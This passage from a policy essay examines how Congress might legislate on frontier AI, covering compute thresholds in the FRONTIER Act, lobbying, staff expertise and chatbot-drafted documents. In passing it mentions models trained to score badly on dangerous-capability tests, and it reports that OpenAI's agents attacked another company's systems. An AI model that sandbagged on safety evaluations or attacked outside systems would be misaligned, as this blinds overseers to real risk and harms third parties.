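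King wants Congress to allow changes both ways. If the department cut the threshold to 10²⁵ in 2028, the law would cover the dangerous model again that year and the next, but not in 2030, when training it would take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. A new threshold could also take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, and in that time the operations needed would fall by about 40 percent. King therefore also suggests covering any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous abilities. Such tests measure the danger more directly than a count of operations does, though officials would have to keep them up to date and make sure developers could not train a model to do badly on them.

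Earlier bills gave agencies even less freedom. ETO AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) reproduces a clause under which the Commerce Department would send Congress recommended changes every two years. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a 2025 bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Under either arrangement, aides would again have to find floor time to change one number.

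One respectable argument for the one-way clause is that a power to lower the threshold would let the department regulate more companies without a vote, and sponsors who need Republican support may not be able to offer that. The clause also does less damage at the upper levels than it first appears to, because the heavier duties depend on revenue and spending as well as computation. Even if the department could lower the threshold, the $40 million company would owe only model reports and incident reports. But the emergency power to suspend a model applies only above the threshold, so under the clause the department could not suspend that company's model.

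Rydell's definition of a nuclear explosive still works after more than thirty years because a pound of TNT releases the same energy now as it did in 1994. AI has no equally stable measure. A nuclear specialist could set a failed bill aside for six years and then reuse it, but an aide who did the same with an AI bill would first have to recheck its central definition.

### Companies, lobbyists and chatbots

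Much of the expertise on nuclear weapons was inside the government. Rydell came from a national laboratory, Combs from the State Department and Doug George from intelligence. Many of the people who best understand advanced AI work for the companies that build it, which offer pay and shares that Congress cannot match. An AI specialist who stayed on a committee staff for twenty years would give up a lot of money.

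Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gets calls from aides with no more direction than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how company briefings and technology fellowships, some of them linked to industry, fill that gap in knowledge. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million.

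These sums cover all of the companies' lobbying in Washington, and energy companies and utilities spent far more during the climate fight of 2009 and 2010. AI lobbyists may have more influence per dollar, because they bring technical knowledge that many offices lack. Their aims also differ. In September OpenAI wrote to congressional offices asking for mandatory national safety rules. The coalition that drafted the 2009 climate blueprint also wanted a law, and its corporate members used their involvement to obtain free permits.

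AI has changed how congressional staff draft documents. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the House has bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot and that about half are in use. One Republican aide uses it to write amendments to spending bills, and his subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses and questions for a hearing. The Post also found that an aide to Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, had pasted a chatbot's reply, including its time stamp, into the public summary of a defense bill amendment.

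Such tools could help a small minority office like Weiss's in the 1980s, because they can search old hearings and produce a first draft in minutes. Another aide had a chatbot build a database from years of his text messages with reporters, so he could look up whom he had approached about a subject and how it went. If staff did the same with their policy contacts and left the records to their successors, less would be lost when they departed.

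Several of the harder tasks in the earlier cases did not involve writing. Weiss had to recognise which of McClure's amendments would gut the export bill. Rosengarten had to find out that Lindsey Graham might support a climate bill, and somebody had to persuade each sponsor that a concession was worth making. Easier drafting may add to this work, since members can file more amendments and somebody has to read them.

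The FRONTIER Act needs a careful reader too. The text dated July 22 numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but other clauses refer to them by letter. The clause on raising the threshold cites a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. A court would probably work out what the sponsors meant, but an experienced committee counsel should catch these errors before a vote.

### More openings, less time

AI staff have more opportunities to act than most of their predecessors did. Weiss had one major shock, India's nuclear test in 1974. India's next tests, and Pakistan's first, came in 1998, near the end of his Senate career. AI staff had the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation within three months. They also have at least fifteen committees to approach, a yearly defense bill, and state laws to copy from.

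They can also offer both sides something. Developers want one set of national rules instead of several sets of state rules, and safety advocates want binding rules. Obernolte and Trahan built their bill around that exchange. No comparable bargain was available on climate in 2010, when much of the opposition wanted no limit on emissions.

Voters also seem interested. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the select committee, said in September that AI was consistently among the top concerns his constituents raised with him. Few members could have said the same about plutonium reprocessing in 1978 or the Nunn-Lugar programme after 1991.

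AI staff may not have as much time as earlier staff did. Rydell worked on his sanctions bill for about five years, and Waxman needed 15 for his tobacco law. The House task force decided in December 2024 that Congress could not be expected to act at once, and 19 months later OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. Two years is a long time in this field, and bills that haven't passed by the end of a two-year Congress expire.

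A law also takes time to have any effect. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until about July to write the minimum standards for risk plans, and large developers would have until January 2028 to publish plans that met them. At the rates in the example, the dangerous model would have dropped below the threshold by then.

An aide working on AI therefore cannot count on a good proposal being as useful in ten years as it is now. Patient work on nuclear exports had the great advantage that good proposals stayed useful that long. For AI, chances to legislate are more valuable in the near term, especially for modest provisions such as reporting duties, review dates and a threshold that can be raised or lowered. Staff could get those into a bill this year or next without having solved the harder problem of making an advanced model safe.
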